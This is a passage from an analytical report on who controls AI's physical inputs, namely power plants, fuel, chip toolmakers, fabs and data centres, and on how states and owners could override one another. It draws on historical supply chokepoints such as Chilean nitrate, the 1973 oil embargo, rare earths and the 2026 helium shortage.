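This difference would limit a utility's leverage even if nobody regulated its prices. A customer who could get a private plant running as soon as a grid connection would pay at most that 2 to 6 percent to avoid building one. If the private plant would take two years longer, the customer could lose two years of revenue, and the utility could demand far more. Its bargaining power therefore depends on how quickly customers can get generators.

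Private power is also harder to keep running. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at 99.93 percent, or about six hours without power a year. Some off-grid projects plan for 99 or 99.9 percent, which means about 88 or 9 hours without power a year, and hope to do better once they connect to the grid.

One reason is that a grid has thousands of machines to absorb a sudden change, while an isolated site has only its own. At xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second as the chips worked in step. Swings like these wear out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth them. An isolated site also needs enough current during a short circuit to trip its circuit breakers. Spinning generators supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but batteries, solar panels and fuel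 cells supply at most about twice theirs.

AI companies have become more willing to accept power interruptions. Microsoft designed its Fairwater site in Atlanta without backup generators or battery-backed power supplies for the AI chips, because it chose a location with a very reliable utility. This saves money but makes the chips more exposed to a power cutoff than those in an ordinary data center.

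S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) points out that an operator with its own plant takes on the financial and reliability risks that a utility would otherwise carry. Amazon can bear those risks, but a smaller company may be stuck if lenders want a signed customer before lending and customers want to see equipment on order before they sign.

### Turbines, gas pipelines and solar panels

Gas accounts for more than 80 percent of planned on-site power, according to Rabobank, so developers need turbines or engines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Holbrook and colleagues report that the earliest open delivery slots are now after 2030. In one resale, a buyer paid 16 percent above the fixed price for an earlier slot, or 46 percent above it once all costs were included. The developer of Microsoft's Texas plant reserved turbines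 years before it had a customer, and told Argus that this was critical to winning the deal.

Turbine makers, unlike utilities, can choose their customers and raise their prices, but buyers have found a substitute in gas engines, which do the same job in smaller units. Some of these are derived from truck engines. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year, and the engine maker INNIO plans to roughly triple its output by 2030. ASML has no such competitors, so the wait for generators should be easier to shorten than a wait for EUV machines.

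The makers keep some leverage after delivery. One type of Caterpillar engine needs its upper parts overhauled after 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years of near-constant use, and a complete overhaul after 80,000. A data center that couldn't get parts would gradually lose its generators, much as it would lose its chips if the fabs stopped delivering. Some turbine parts also depend on scarce minerals such as yttrium, which manufacturers use in protective coatings for the blades. China began requiring export licenses for yttrium in April 2025.

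A gas plant without stored fuel shuts down within hours if its pipeline stops delivering, so the pipeline is a more immediate threat than the turbine maker. Buyers protect themselves with firm contracts, which reserve a daily amount of gas, because suppliers can interrupt cheaper service when the pipeline is full. Few sites have reserved enough. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas campus, has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW, while its pending air permit would cover 5,230 MW. Some developers build their own pipelines or plan to store liquefied gas on site.

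Pipelines can also delay a project before it starts. Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center in New Mexico for OpenAI, needs a pipeline that was due in August 2026. The pipeline company moved the date to February 2027, though it had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, but not enough for the full 2.45 GW until mid-2028.

Solar panels avoid this kind of dependence because sunlight needs no pipeline, but they are hard to scale. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a data center drawing a steady 1 GW needs at least 4 GW of them. It would also need 16 GWh of batteries to cover 16 hours without strong sun. Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. With the grid as backup, it was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven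 months. The 1 GW site would need about 250 times as much storage, even if no day were cloudy.

Cost is another obstacle. S&P Global's comparison favors an efficient gas plant over solar panels and batteries. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) finds that every low-carbon option for on-site power costs more than grid power, and that hydrogen would still cost about 1.9 times as much after $1 trillion of investment.

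Solar power would also shift dependence toward China, which makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and about the same share of its lithium-ion batteries. China also refines most of the graphite used in those batteries. It could stop an AI company from adding panels, but not from using the ones it already has, which last 25 years or more. In a long dispute, an owner of solar panels would be far safer than an owner of a gas plant.

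### Can the neighbors say no?

All of these projects need sites, which are harder to find because 71 percent of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data center in their area. That opposition can stop a project only where officials have the power to issue a binding refusal. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers after residents fought a large proposal. That same month Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water, but the developer switched to a cooling system that needs little water and continued outside the city limits.

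In Texas, residents often have no such vote, because counties have almost no zoning powers. The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) describes a 1,200 MW private gas plant near New Braunfels that state policy favored, and includes an interview with a woman across the road who expected it to destroy her way of life.

Opponents can also challenge a plant's air permit. Federal law requires a long review of any plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate Holbrook and colleagues use as an illustration, a plant reaches that limit at about 259 MW. Larger projects have to split into separate plants, limit their hours, use cleaner equipment or go through the review.

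Project Jupiter's developers first proposed two sets of turbines, each just under the limit. After New Mexico received about 7,155 public comments and planned a hearing, the developers withdrew both applications in April 2026. They reapplied with fuel cells, which emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. In August the state's Supreme Court suspended the permit process, and on September 1 it refused to lift the suspension even temporarily. Nebius, a cloud company with a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft, has had similar trouble in New Jersey. Cleanview reports that seven of Nebius's nine planned deliveries depended on an on-site gas plant that was struggling to get an air permit. Nebius has also switched to fuel cells.

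Developers can also move. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center a short distance away, across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi treated the turbines as temporary equipment and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, its permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

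Local refusal thus has the same weakness as a boycott by data center owners. One town controls a tiny share of the possible sites, and if its neighbors refuse, a town that accepts can collect all the tax revenue. A state can block many more sites, but developers can go to Texas. Communities also lose most of their leverage when construction ends, since a running data center rarely needs their approval again. The main exception is the federal operating permit for large polluters, which must be renewed every five years.

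### A grid that the state owns

China has fewer of these obstacles. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run almost all of its transmission, and state companies own most of its large power plants. The government can plan a power plant, a transmission line and a data center together, and local residents have few ways to block them. In 2024 China added about 430 GW of generating capacity, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49 GW. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run for fewer hours than gas or nuclear plants, so the gap in electricity produced is smaller than the gap in capacity.

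Faster construction has not put China ahead in AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's total, which suggests that they run short of chips well before power. An American AI company with chips in storage might pay a very high price for an early grid connection, while a Chinese company with spare electricity would pay for chips instead.

The Chinese state can still cut off electricity more easily than an American utility can. In August 2022, a drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan, and the provincial government ordered factories in most of the province to close for six days to save electricity for homes, then extended the order. Foxconn, Toyota and the battery maker CATL stopped work at plants there.

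## Are the decisive owners firms, states or individuals?

In China, the state can order factories to close and also owns the power lines that supply them. In most other countries, a power line, data center or fab has a legal owner, managers who run it, and a government that can sometimes overrule both. The table shows who fills these roles in seven large cases. Its shareholdings come from TSMC's 2025 annual report, the *Corporate governance* section of ASML's 2025 annual report, and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

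| Layer and case | Legal owner | Who runs it daily | Who can overrule them | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tools: ASML | Many shareholders, the largest with 6.83% | ASML's executives | Its supervisory board; the Dutch government, through export licenses | Netherlands |
| Fabs: TSMC | Many shareholders; a Taiwanese state fund has 6.38% | TSMC's executives | Its board; Taiwan's government | Taiwan, with fabs abroad |
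| Data centers: Meta | Many shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg controls 13.5% of the shares | Meta's executives | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of the votes; US authorities | United States |
| Data centers: Humain | Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | Humain's executives | The Saudi crown prince; the US government, through chip licenses | Saudi Arabia |
| Power plants: Eddystone, Pennsylvania | Constellation, which has many shareholders | Constellation, on instructions from PJM | The US Department of Energy, in emergencies | United States |
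| Grids: Georgia Power | Southern Company, which has many shareholders | Georgia Power | Five elected state commissioners; federal regulators | United States |
| Grids: State Grid | China's central government | State Grid's control centers | The cabinet and the Communist Party | China |

### Companies that nobody controls

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and no single shareholder controls it. Each share carries one vote, and the largest shareholder, the investment firm BlackRock, has 6.83 percent. Capital Research and Management has 5.09 percent, and ASML's executives and supervisory board members together own 0.01 percent.

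Dutch law gives a supervisory board much of the power over a large company. ASML's board has nine members, all from outside the company. It appoints the executives and can suspend them, and the strategy, the budget and major investments need its approval. Shareholders elect the board's members from candidates the board nominates. If shareholders lose confidence in the board, they can dismiss all its members at once, and a court in Amsterdam then appoints one or more replacements. The employees' works council can recommend candidates for a third of the seats, and the board can reject them only in limited circumstances.

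A takeover would not easily change this. An independent foundation can buy special shares whenever it thinks a bid or a shareholder vote threatens ASML's interests. It can buy as many of these as there are ordinary shares, about 388 million, at a face value of €0.09 each, and must pay only a quarter of that up front. For about €8.7 million, the foundation could get just over half the votes in a company worth hundreds of billions of euros.

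An ASML executive who stopped selling machines to force a change on the AI industry would therefore need the supervisors' support. The supervisors would need shareholders to tolerate the lost sales, although shareholders need at least six weeks to call a meeting. The company could refuse to sell as a matter of policy only if several groups agreed or a government ordered it to.

TSMC's ownership is similar, except that a government is among the larger shareholders. Taiwan's National Development Fund holds 6.38 percent of the shares and, according to TSMC, one of ten board seats. Singapore's government holds 2.08 percent and Norway's central bank 1.81 percent. The largest entry in the register, at 20.49 percent, combines the shares that trade in the United States, which belong to many investors. TSMC approved dividends of about NT$570 billion for 2025, so Taiwan's fund should receive about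 NT$36 billion, or more than $1 billion.

The Taiwanese government's fund cannot outvote TSMC's other shareholders, but the government has little need to. It can refuse export licenses, and TSMC needs its approval for large investments abroad. It would have these powers even if it owned no shares. Norway and Singapore have no such authority over TSMC, so their shares give them income but very little control.

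### Where one person can decide

Some companies give their founders shares that carry extra votes. At Meta, an ordinary share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. Zuckerberg controls nearly all the Class B shares, so he has 60.8 percent of the votes with 13.5 percent of the stock.

Other Meta shareholders have tried to give every share an equal vote. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page on an investor network's website, quotes supporters who put outside shareholders' support for the change at 84 percent in 2024. When the proposal came up again in 2026, Meta's board opposed it, arguing that the present structure lets the company focus on the long term. Barchart reports that shareholders voted down the outside investors' proposals at the meeting. Even if every shareholder except Zuckerberg had voted for equal votes, the proposal would have received only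 39.2 percent.

Zuckerberg could thus decide to switch off about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Doing so would give him little leverage, since Meta has no tenants and would mostly harm itself. He doesn't need to own the buildings to have this control. Meta rents its Hyperion campus in Louisiana from a venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake.

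Elon Musk's control of SpaceX matters more to other companies because about half of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to SpaceX. Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and Fortune (2026) put his share after the sale at about 82.4 percent. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board, and Musk has most of the Class B votes. SpaceX is also a "controlled company", which frees it from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. If Musk wanted to end the Anthropic contract at the first opportunity, no shareholder or director could stop him for long.

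He would still have to raise the money. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, Axios reports. It had already committed more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion it planned to raise, mostly to repaying debt and buying radio spectrum. Fortune calculates that this left less than $18 billion for AI. Lenders have no vote at SpaceX, but they can refuse to finance it if it turns away its best customer.

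Private companies can be just as easy for a few people to control, and some are essential to chipmaking. The lasers in ASML's EUV machines come from Trumpf, a German company that belongs to the Leibinger family. The mirrors come from Zeiss, which belongs to a foundation. A family that owns a company doesn't have to persuade public shareholders or worry about a hostile takeover. The Leibingers could in principle stop ASML from producing new EUV machines, at least until the German government intervened.

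In Saudi Arabia, the individual owner and the government are hard to separate. The country's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which is building data centers there. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both and is also the prime minister, so nobody inside the country can overrule him. But Humain needs American chips. In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce allowed it to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced accelerators, and the department could refuse the next request.

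### How states override owners

The United States licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In April 2025, the Department of Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier restrictions, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. The government reversed its position three months later. The Netherlands licenses exports under the European Union's 2021 regulation on goods with military uses and a 2023 Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government extended that rule to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. No extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine has ever gone to a customer in China.

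Governments can block a sale through licensing, and they can also use emergency orders to make an owner keep producing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time. Constellation planned to retire the last two units of its Eddystone plant, which burn oil and gas, on May 31, 2025. The day before, the secretary ordered the company to keep them available, and has renewed the order since. Constellation could not close the units, though it can recover its costs from electricity customers.

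Under the same law, the energy secretary authorized ERCOT to call on data centers' backup generators during a winter storm in January 2026. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents a broader power to put government orders ahead of a company's other business. In January 2001, Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used it to make gas companies keep selling to a California utility that could barely pay its bills. The companies had a good commercial reason to refuse these sales, but for a few weeks they could not.

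Governments can also take control of a company. The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets a minister give orders to a company to protect the supply of essential goods. In September 2025, the economy minister used it on Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia could no longer move equipment or replace managers without permission. A court also suspended the Chinese chief executive and gave an administrator the voting rights on almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. Wingtech remained the legal owner but lost effective control within days.

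American presidents have less freedom to do this. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could provide both the authority and the money, so the ruling protects owners from a president acting alone more than from the state as a whole.

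The mildest method is to buy shares. In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money was grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and critics dispute whether that law allowed it to ask for shares in return. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel ever gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes selling that majority less attractive. Otherwise, the stake gives the government much less control over Intel than it already had through export licenses.

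This weakens the case that private owners would hold a veto. A power plant owner who refused to supply an AI-run economy would receive the same kind of order Constellation did, and the government would have far more reason to issue it. But such orders depend on people to carry them out, as engineers did in 2025 when they kept Eddystone running because Constellation obeyed the law.

### What a state can do abroad

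The Dutch minister could decide who managed Nexperia's head office, but he had no power over its factory in Dongguan, China, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's products. In early October 2025, the Chinese government banned exports from that factory. Carmakers began to run short of basic chips that cost a few cents each, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. In November the minister suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in place.

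A state can have some power over foreign companies that depend on its suppliers. The United States claims authority over certain foreign products that contain American parts or were made with American technology. This gives it influence over ASML, whose EUV machines use light sources the company makes in San Diego. Such rules can only prevent sales, so Washington could make it very hard for ASML to supply a customer, but it has no way to order a factory in the Netherlands to build more machines.

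A government that wants to command a factory's production has to have the factory in its own territory. TSMC owns all of its Arizona subsidiary, yet American emergency law applies there as fully as it does to American-owned companies. Taiwan would keep some influence, because the Arizona fabs still rely on engineers and packaging in Taiwan. China faces the same limit as an owner. Its state-owned company State Grid holds 40 percent of the company that runs the Philippine power grid, but must follow Philippine law there.

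Competition law has similar limits. Akimitsu argues that antitrust authorities have the most influence over the least concentrated layers, cloud companies and AI developers, and the least influence over the most concentrated ones. A merger review cannot "subpoena a foreign state's refining capacity" or create a second maker of EUV machines. Akimitsu says that power shifts from firms to countries further up the supply chain, so governments use export controls and subsidies there instead.

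Competition authorities do sometimes decide what foreign companies may do. In 2018 Qualcomm, an American chip designer, abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China's regulator had not approved it. Both companies sold too much in China to ignore the regulator. But this was only a power to block a merger. No court order would have given ASML a competitor, because a rival would have to match two decades of engineering.

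The Netherlands, Taiwan, the United States and China can therefore each interrupt some step in the production of AI hardware, but none can complete every step alone. Like Cournot's separate owners, each would gain if the others' monopolies disappeared.

### Do rulers with resource income need their people less?

If states can overrule most owners, much depends on whom the states answer to. According to the rentier-state argument, a ruler funded by oil can keep taxes low, which removes one reason for people to demand a say in government, and can pay for generous services and a large police force. An AI-run economy might put any government that could tax or own its data centers in the same position. The US federal government now gets about half its revenue from individual income taxes and about a third from payroll taxes, and most of that comes from wages. If wages shrank to a small part of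 national income, the federal government would have to get most of its revenue from capital income.

The best-known test of the oil argument is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, which covers 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found that higher fuel exports as a share of a country's economy predicted a lower democracy score five years later, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for the explanations based on low taxes combined with government spending and on stronger security forces, and for a third, that oil wealth does not move people into the factory and office jobs where they learn to organize.

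In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences are centuries old. A dictator may also be more willing than an elected government to pump oil quickly, so that dictatorship leads to oil dependence. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, or at least fall behind similar countries without oil. They found no such pattern, and in some of their tests oil seemed to help democracy slightly.

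Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* that analyzing two centuries of data as a single period obscures a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in poor countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. Using the same data, they found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely, but only after nationalization.

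The reply is persuasive, and it narrows the claim. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power once they control the revenue, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If AI works like oil, an AI-run economy would probably strengthen rulers who already answer to nobody, such as Saudi Arabia's. The oil evidence is more reassuring for democracies, but oil states still need human workers, and an AI-run economy might not.

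Who collects the income also matters. If private companies kept most of it, as foreign oil companies once did, a government would be less able to ignore its people but might come to depend on a few large taxpayers, which would make those companies harder to overrule. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that companies use market power to gain political power, which they then use to protect their market power.

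### Voters, workers and shareholders

For now, several of the owners in the table need ordinary people. Georgia Power's customers elect the commissioners who set its prices. In November 2025, after electricity bills had risen several times, two challengers beat sitting commissioners with more than 60 percent of the vote. Anger about data centers played a large part in the campaign. But the vote came too late to affect the company's largest decision in years. On December 19, before the winners took office, the old commission unanimously approved about 10,000 MW of new capacity for Georgia Power, mainly to serve data centers.

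Voting does not depend on having a job, so this kind of control could outlast the automation of work, though employees' influence probably could not. TSMC set aside about NT$206 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for its staff for 2025, or 36 cents for every dollar of dividends to shareholders. Focus Taiwan reports that profit sharing was set to rise by more than 30 percent in 2026. TSMC's own rules require it to share only 1 percent of profit, but it pays far more because it has to keep its engineers. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, shareholders could keep most of that money, and ASML's works council would represent fewer and fewer people.

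Consumers are harder to judge. Meta earns nearly all its revenue by showing ads to people who have money to spend. If those people lived on government payments, Meta would depend on the government to keep paying them, and the government would depend on taxes from companies like Meta. Either could reduce the payments without losing any work it needed.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control each would give citizens. A basic income gives people money but no ownership of the machines. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares on everyone's behalf, so it can vote at shareholder meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Citizens who held shares directly could do both without relying on the state.

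The argument for more control is that payments to people who produce nothing might not last. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be excessive. Rich countries already support elderly and disabled people, many of whom do no paid work. Wealthy taxpayers comply partly because the rest would punish anyone who cheated, and this could in principle continue forever. But Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it.

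Alaska's oil fund offers modest evidence for the view that people are safer owning shares than receiving a payment that politicians set each year. The fund has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would give ever since. The dividend has survived, but Alaskans have not been able to protect its size by voting, even though it is very popular.

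Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version, in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a switch to shut it down. This would come close to restoring the power to strike. Each citizen's share would be tiny, so the switches would matter only if many people used them together. If every adult owned an equal share of the data centers and 30 percent of them switched off, the controlled-share formula, with an elasticity of 2, implies that computing would cost 43 percent more, which would hurt the economy without stopping it. Trammell and Ho warn that such switches would carry immense risks if governments introduced them badly, since anyone who could hijack them could attack the whole economy.

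### Should electricity come with conditions?

Governments could use their authority over the grid to give the public more control without changing who owns anything. Some writers on AI safety propose that very large data centers should have to meet conditions before connecting to the grid. The operator would disclose its main customers and whether it trains or runs the most advanced models, and independent auditors would check these claims. The operator would also have to show that it could shut down in an emergency without cutting off a hospital or bank that used the same building.

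Governments already attach other conditions to electricity. Singapore rations new data center capacity and chooses among applicants partly by how clean their energy is. Ireland requires new data centers to bring their own generation or storage. Québec comes closest to regulating what the computers do, with a separate electricity rate for cryptocurrency mining. Miners must accept cuts of up to 95 percent of their recent peak use, at two hours' notice, for as many as 300 hours a year. A company that connects for another purpose and then starts mining can face extra costs.

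These precedents show that a utility can treat one kind of computing differently from another, at least where the difference is easy to see. Checking what an AI model does is much harder than recognizing a cryptocurrency mine, and utilities have no staff who could do it. A specialist agency would have to certify the data center before the utility connected the power. In most of the United States, legislators would also have to give utilities the authority to wait for that certification, since utilities must serve customers who meet the existing rules. A grid operator can do little by itself, as FERC showed when it rejected PJM's plan to disconnect some new data centers before other customers.

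Private power is a bigger obstacle, because a data center with its own gas plant needs no grid connection, and strict conditions would give more companies a reason to build such plants. Lawmakers could apply the same conditions to large private generators, which already need air permits in most places, but companies could then move to a state or country with looser rules. Conditions would work best if the main host countries adopted them together, while developers still had good reasons to want the grid. Amazon and Vantage both plan to connect their off-grid sites eventually, so a rule that applied at connection would still cover those sites.

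The conditions would also strengthen whoever runs the government. An official who knows which customers use a data center, and who can have its power cut, could protect the public from a dangerous AI system or silence a political opponent before an election. Supporters of the conditions therefore want the law to define when officials can order a shutdown, limit how long it lasts and require a review afterward. Courts and voters would have to enforce those limits, but a ruler who no longer needed the public's taxes or work would have less reason to obey court rulings or accept election results.

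## How long did earlier chokepoints last?

When a supplier cuts off its customers, they immediately start looking for another source, and the supplier's power over them lasts only until they find one. Over the past century, wars, embargoes and export bans have repeatedly forced buyers to look for new sources of goods ranging from fertilizer to AI chips.

The table compares nine cases. The fifth column gives the time until buyers could meet their essential needs at a bearable price without the old source. These times are all rough judgments.

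| Case | Share controlled | What buyers lost | How they responded | Until the threat lost most of its force | Who gained what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate, 1914 | Over half of the world's nitrogen fertilizer | All shipments to Germany, through a British blockade | Synthetic ammonia | 1–2 years for German explosives, about 20 years worldwide | Chile: about half its state revenue for decades, from export taxes |
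| Natural rubber, 1942 | About 90% of US supply | Nearly all of it | Stocks, rationing, synthetic rubber | About 2 years | Japan: rubber, but no concessions |
| Arab oil, 1973 | About a third of world output | Direct sales to a few countries, and 7% of world supply | Rerouting, then new fields and lower use | 5 months for the embargo, 12 years for the high price | Producers: a fourfold price, few political concessions |
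| Rare earths, 2010 | About 97% of mining | Shipments to Japan for about 2 months, and part of export quotas | Stocks, thriftier designs, new mines | About 2 years for prices, not yet for refining | China: possibly the release of a ship's captain |
| Russian gas, 2022 | About 45% of EU imports | Most pipeline gas | Gas by ship, lower use | About 1 year | Russia: high prices for some months, then a lost market |
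| Chips and tools for China, since 2022 | All EUV machines, nearly all leading AI chips | The best chips and many tools | Stocks, smuggling, Chinese substitutes | Not yet at the leading edge | United States: a lead in computing, at the cost of sales |
| Gallium, 2023 and 2024 | About 99% of production | Unlicensed exports, then all sales to the US | Stocks, third countries, planned refineries | Not yet | China: a bargaining chip in the 2025 trade truce |
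| Rare earths, 2025 | About 90% of refining | Unlicensed exports of seven elements and their magnets | Negotiation, state-backed plants | Not yet | China: looser US export controls |
| Helium, 2026 | 30% of world supply, 88% of Taiwan's imports | Qatar's exports, through war | Stocks, American gas | About 4 months for large fabs | Nobody intended it |

### Months: stocks and other routes

The most recent chokepoint for chipmakers was helium, which fabs use to carry heat away from chips during manufacturing. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) cites a physicist who thinks neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much. In the spring of 2026, Iranian strikes on a gas plant in Qatar and the wartime closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium supply. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought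 nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

By mid-July, the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026). The memory chip maker SK Hynix said its stocks and range of suppliers left almost no chance of disruption. In November, a chemist told Marketplace they had not heard of any company closing a plant.

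The fabs coped because American helium works as well as Qatar's and most of the world's supply was still for sale. They could probably also outbid many other users, since helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost. But their purchases didn't increase the total supply, and CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* described a continuing shortage in October, with one of a Minnesota chipmaker's three suppliers rationing deliveries. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10 to protect its own users, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026). The US government sold off its helium reserve in 2024. It added helium to its list of critical materials only in October 2026, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

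The Arab oil embargo of 1973 shows the limits of rerouting. In October, Arab producers stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries supported Israel. Oil companies sent non-Arab oil to the two targets and Arab oil elsewhere, so the targets' shortages were about as severe as everyone else's. But the producers had also cut their total output, which removed about 7 percent of the world's supply, and rerouting could not replace that oil. By January 1974, the price had roughly quadrupled. The producers lifted the embargo in March, although Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967.

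Rerouting therefore protects a single target as long as other suppliers keep selling. If the owners of power plants or fabs refused to supply an entire AI-run economy, they would cut the total supply, and the economy would have only its stocks to use while it built replacements.

### Years: new wells, mines and terminals

Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's imported gas in 2021. During 2022 it cut off one country after another, and at the end of August it stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany. The price of gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour, against about €20 in a normal year, but fell back below €50 by the spring of 2023. Europeans had used nearly a fifth less gas that winter and imported more of their gas by ship. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

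Germany could move this fast because it chartered a specialized ship as the terminal, and American companies had already spent years building the plants that liquefied much of the gas. EU governments also set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and businesses from energy prices. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, made record profits in the first half of 2022, but in 2023 it reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

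Oil importers had no such spare capacity in the 1970s. They opened fields in Alaska and the North Sea, built more efficient cars and switched power plants to coal and nuclear energy. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 and less than a third in 1985, and the price collapsed in 1986.

New mines for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, also took years. In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and Japanese companies soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within weeks, but the reported stoppage may not have been why, because Japan had other reasons to end the dispute. China had also cut its export quotas that summer, and the prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold before falling back in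 2012.

Japan's state resources agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner, which began refining in Malaysia about two years later. Molycorp, an American company, reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California without a comparable backer and went bankrupt in 2015, after prices fell.

Gallium buyers are now at an early stage of the same process. In November 2025, China suspended its ban on gallium sales to the United States for one year. Three days before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months, to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports for American military use is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

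The aluminum company Alcoa plans to recover up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year in Western Australia, with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments. That would be only about a tenth of world output, but American manufacturers use roughly 20 tonnes a year, so the plant could free the United States from the threat.

### When the substitute is a new technology

Before the First World War, farmers and arms makers got most of their nitrogen from nitrate deposits in the Chilean desert. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF, which opened the first factory in September 1913. The war began eleven months later, and the British navy cut Germany off from Chile.

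Germany's nitrate stocks would not have lasted through a long war. By 1915 BASF had equipment working that turned ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and in 1917 it opened a second, much larger ammonia factory. German farmers still ran short of fertilizer because the army had priority. Ammonia synthesis spread slowly elsewhere, and Chile's nitrate exports were still close to their wartime peak in the 1920s. By the time those exports collapsed in the Depression, many countries had their own ammonia factories.

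The United States replaced natural rubber even faster. By March 1942 Japan had conquered the colonies that supplied about 90 percent of it, and the United States had less than a year's supply in stock. The government rationed gasoline nationwide, mainly to save tires. It also paid about $700 million for some 50 factories and persuaded oil, chemical and tire companies to share their patents. American output of synthetic rubber rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1944. Heavy truck and aircraft tires still needed some natural rubber.

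Both countries started with a process that already worked. BASF had a running ammonia factory, and German chemists had developed a synthetic rubber good enough for tires more than five years before Pearl Harbor. The Americans knew the chemistry through prewar business agreements. Each country needed two or three years to copy and scale up a known method under wartime orders, and inventing one would have taken longer.

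### How far had China come by late 2026?

EUV lithography is also a known method, but only ASML has made it work commercially. China's attempt to do without foreign chips and tools is therefore the closest precedent for replacing the hardware an AI-run economy would depend on. The United States restricted sales of the best AI chips and many chipmaking tools in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on tools in 2023.

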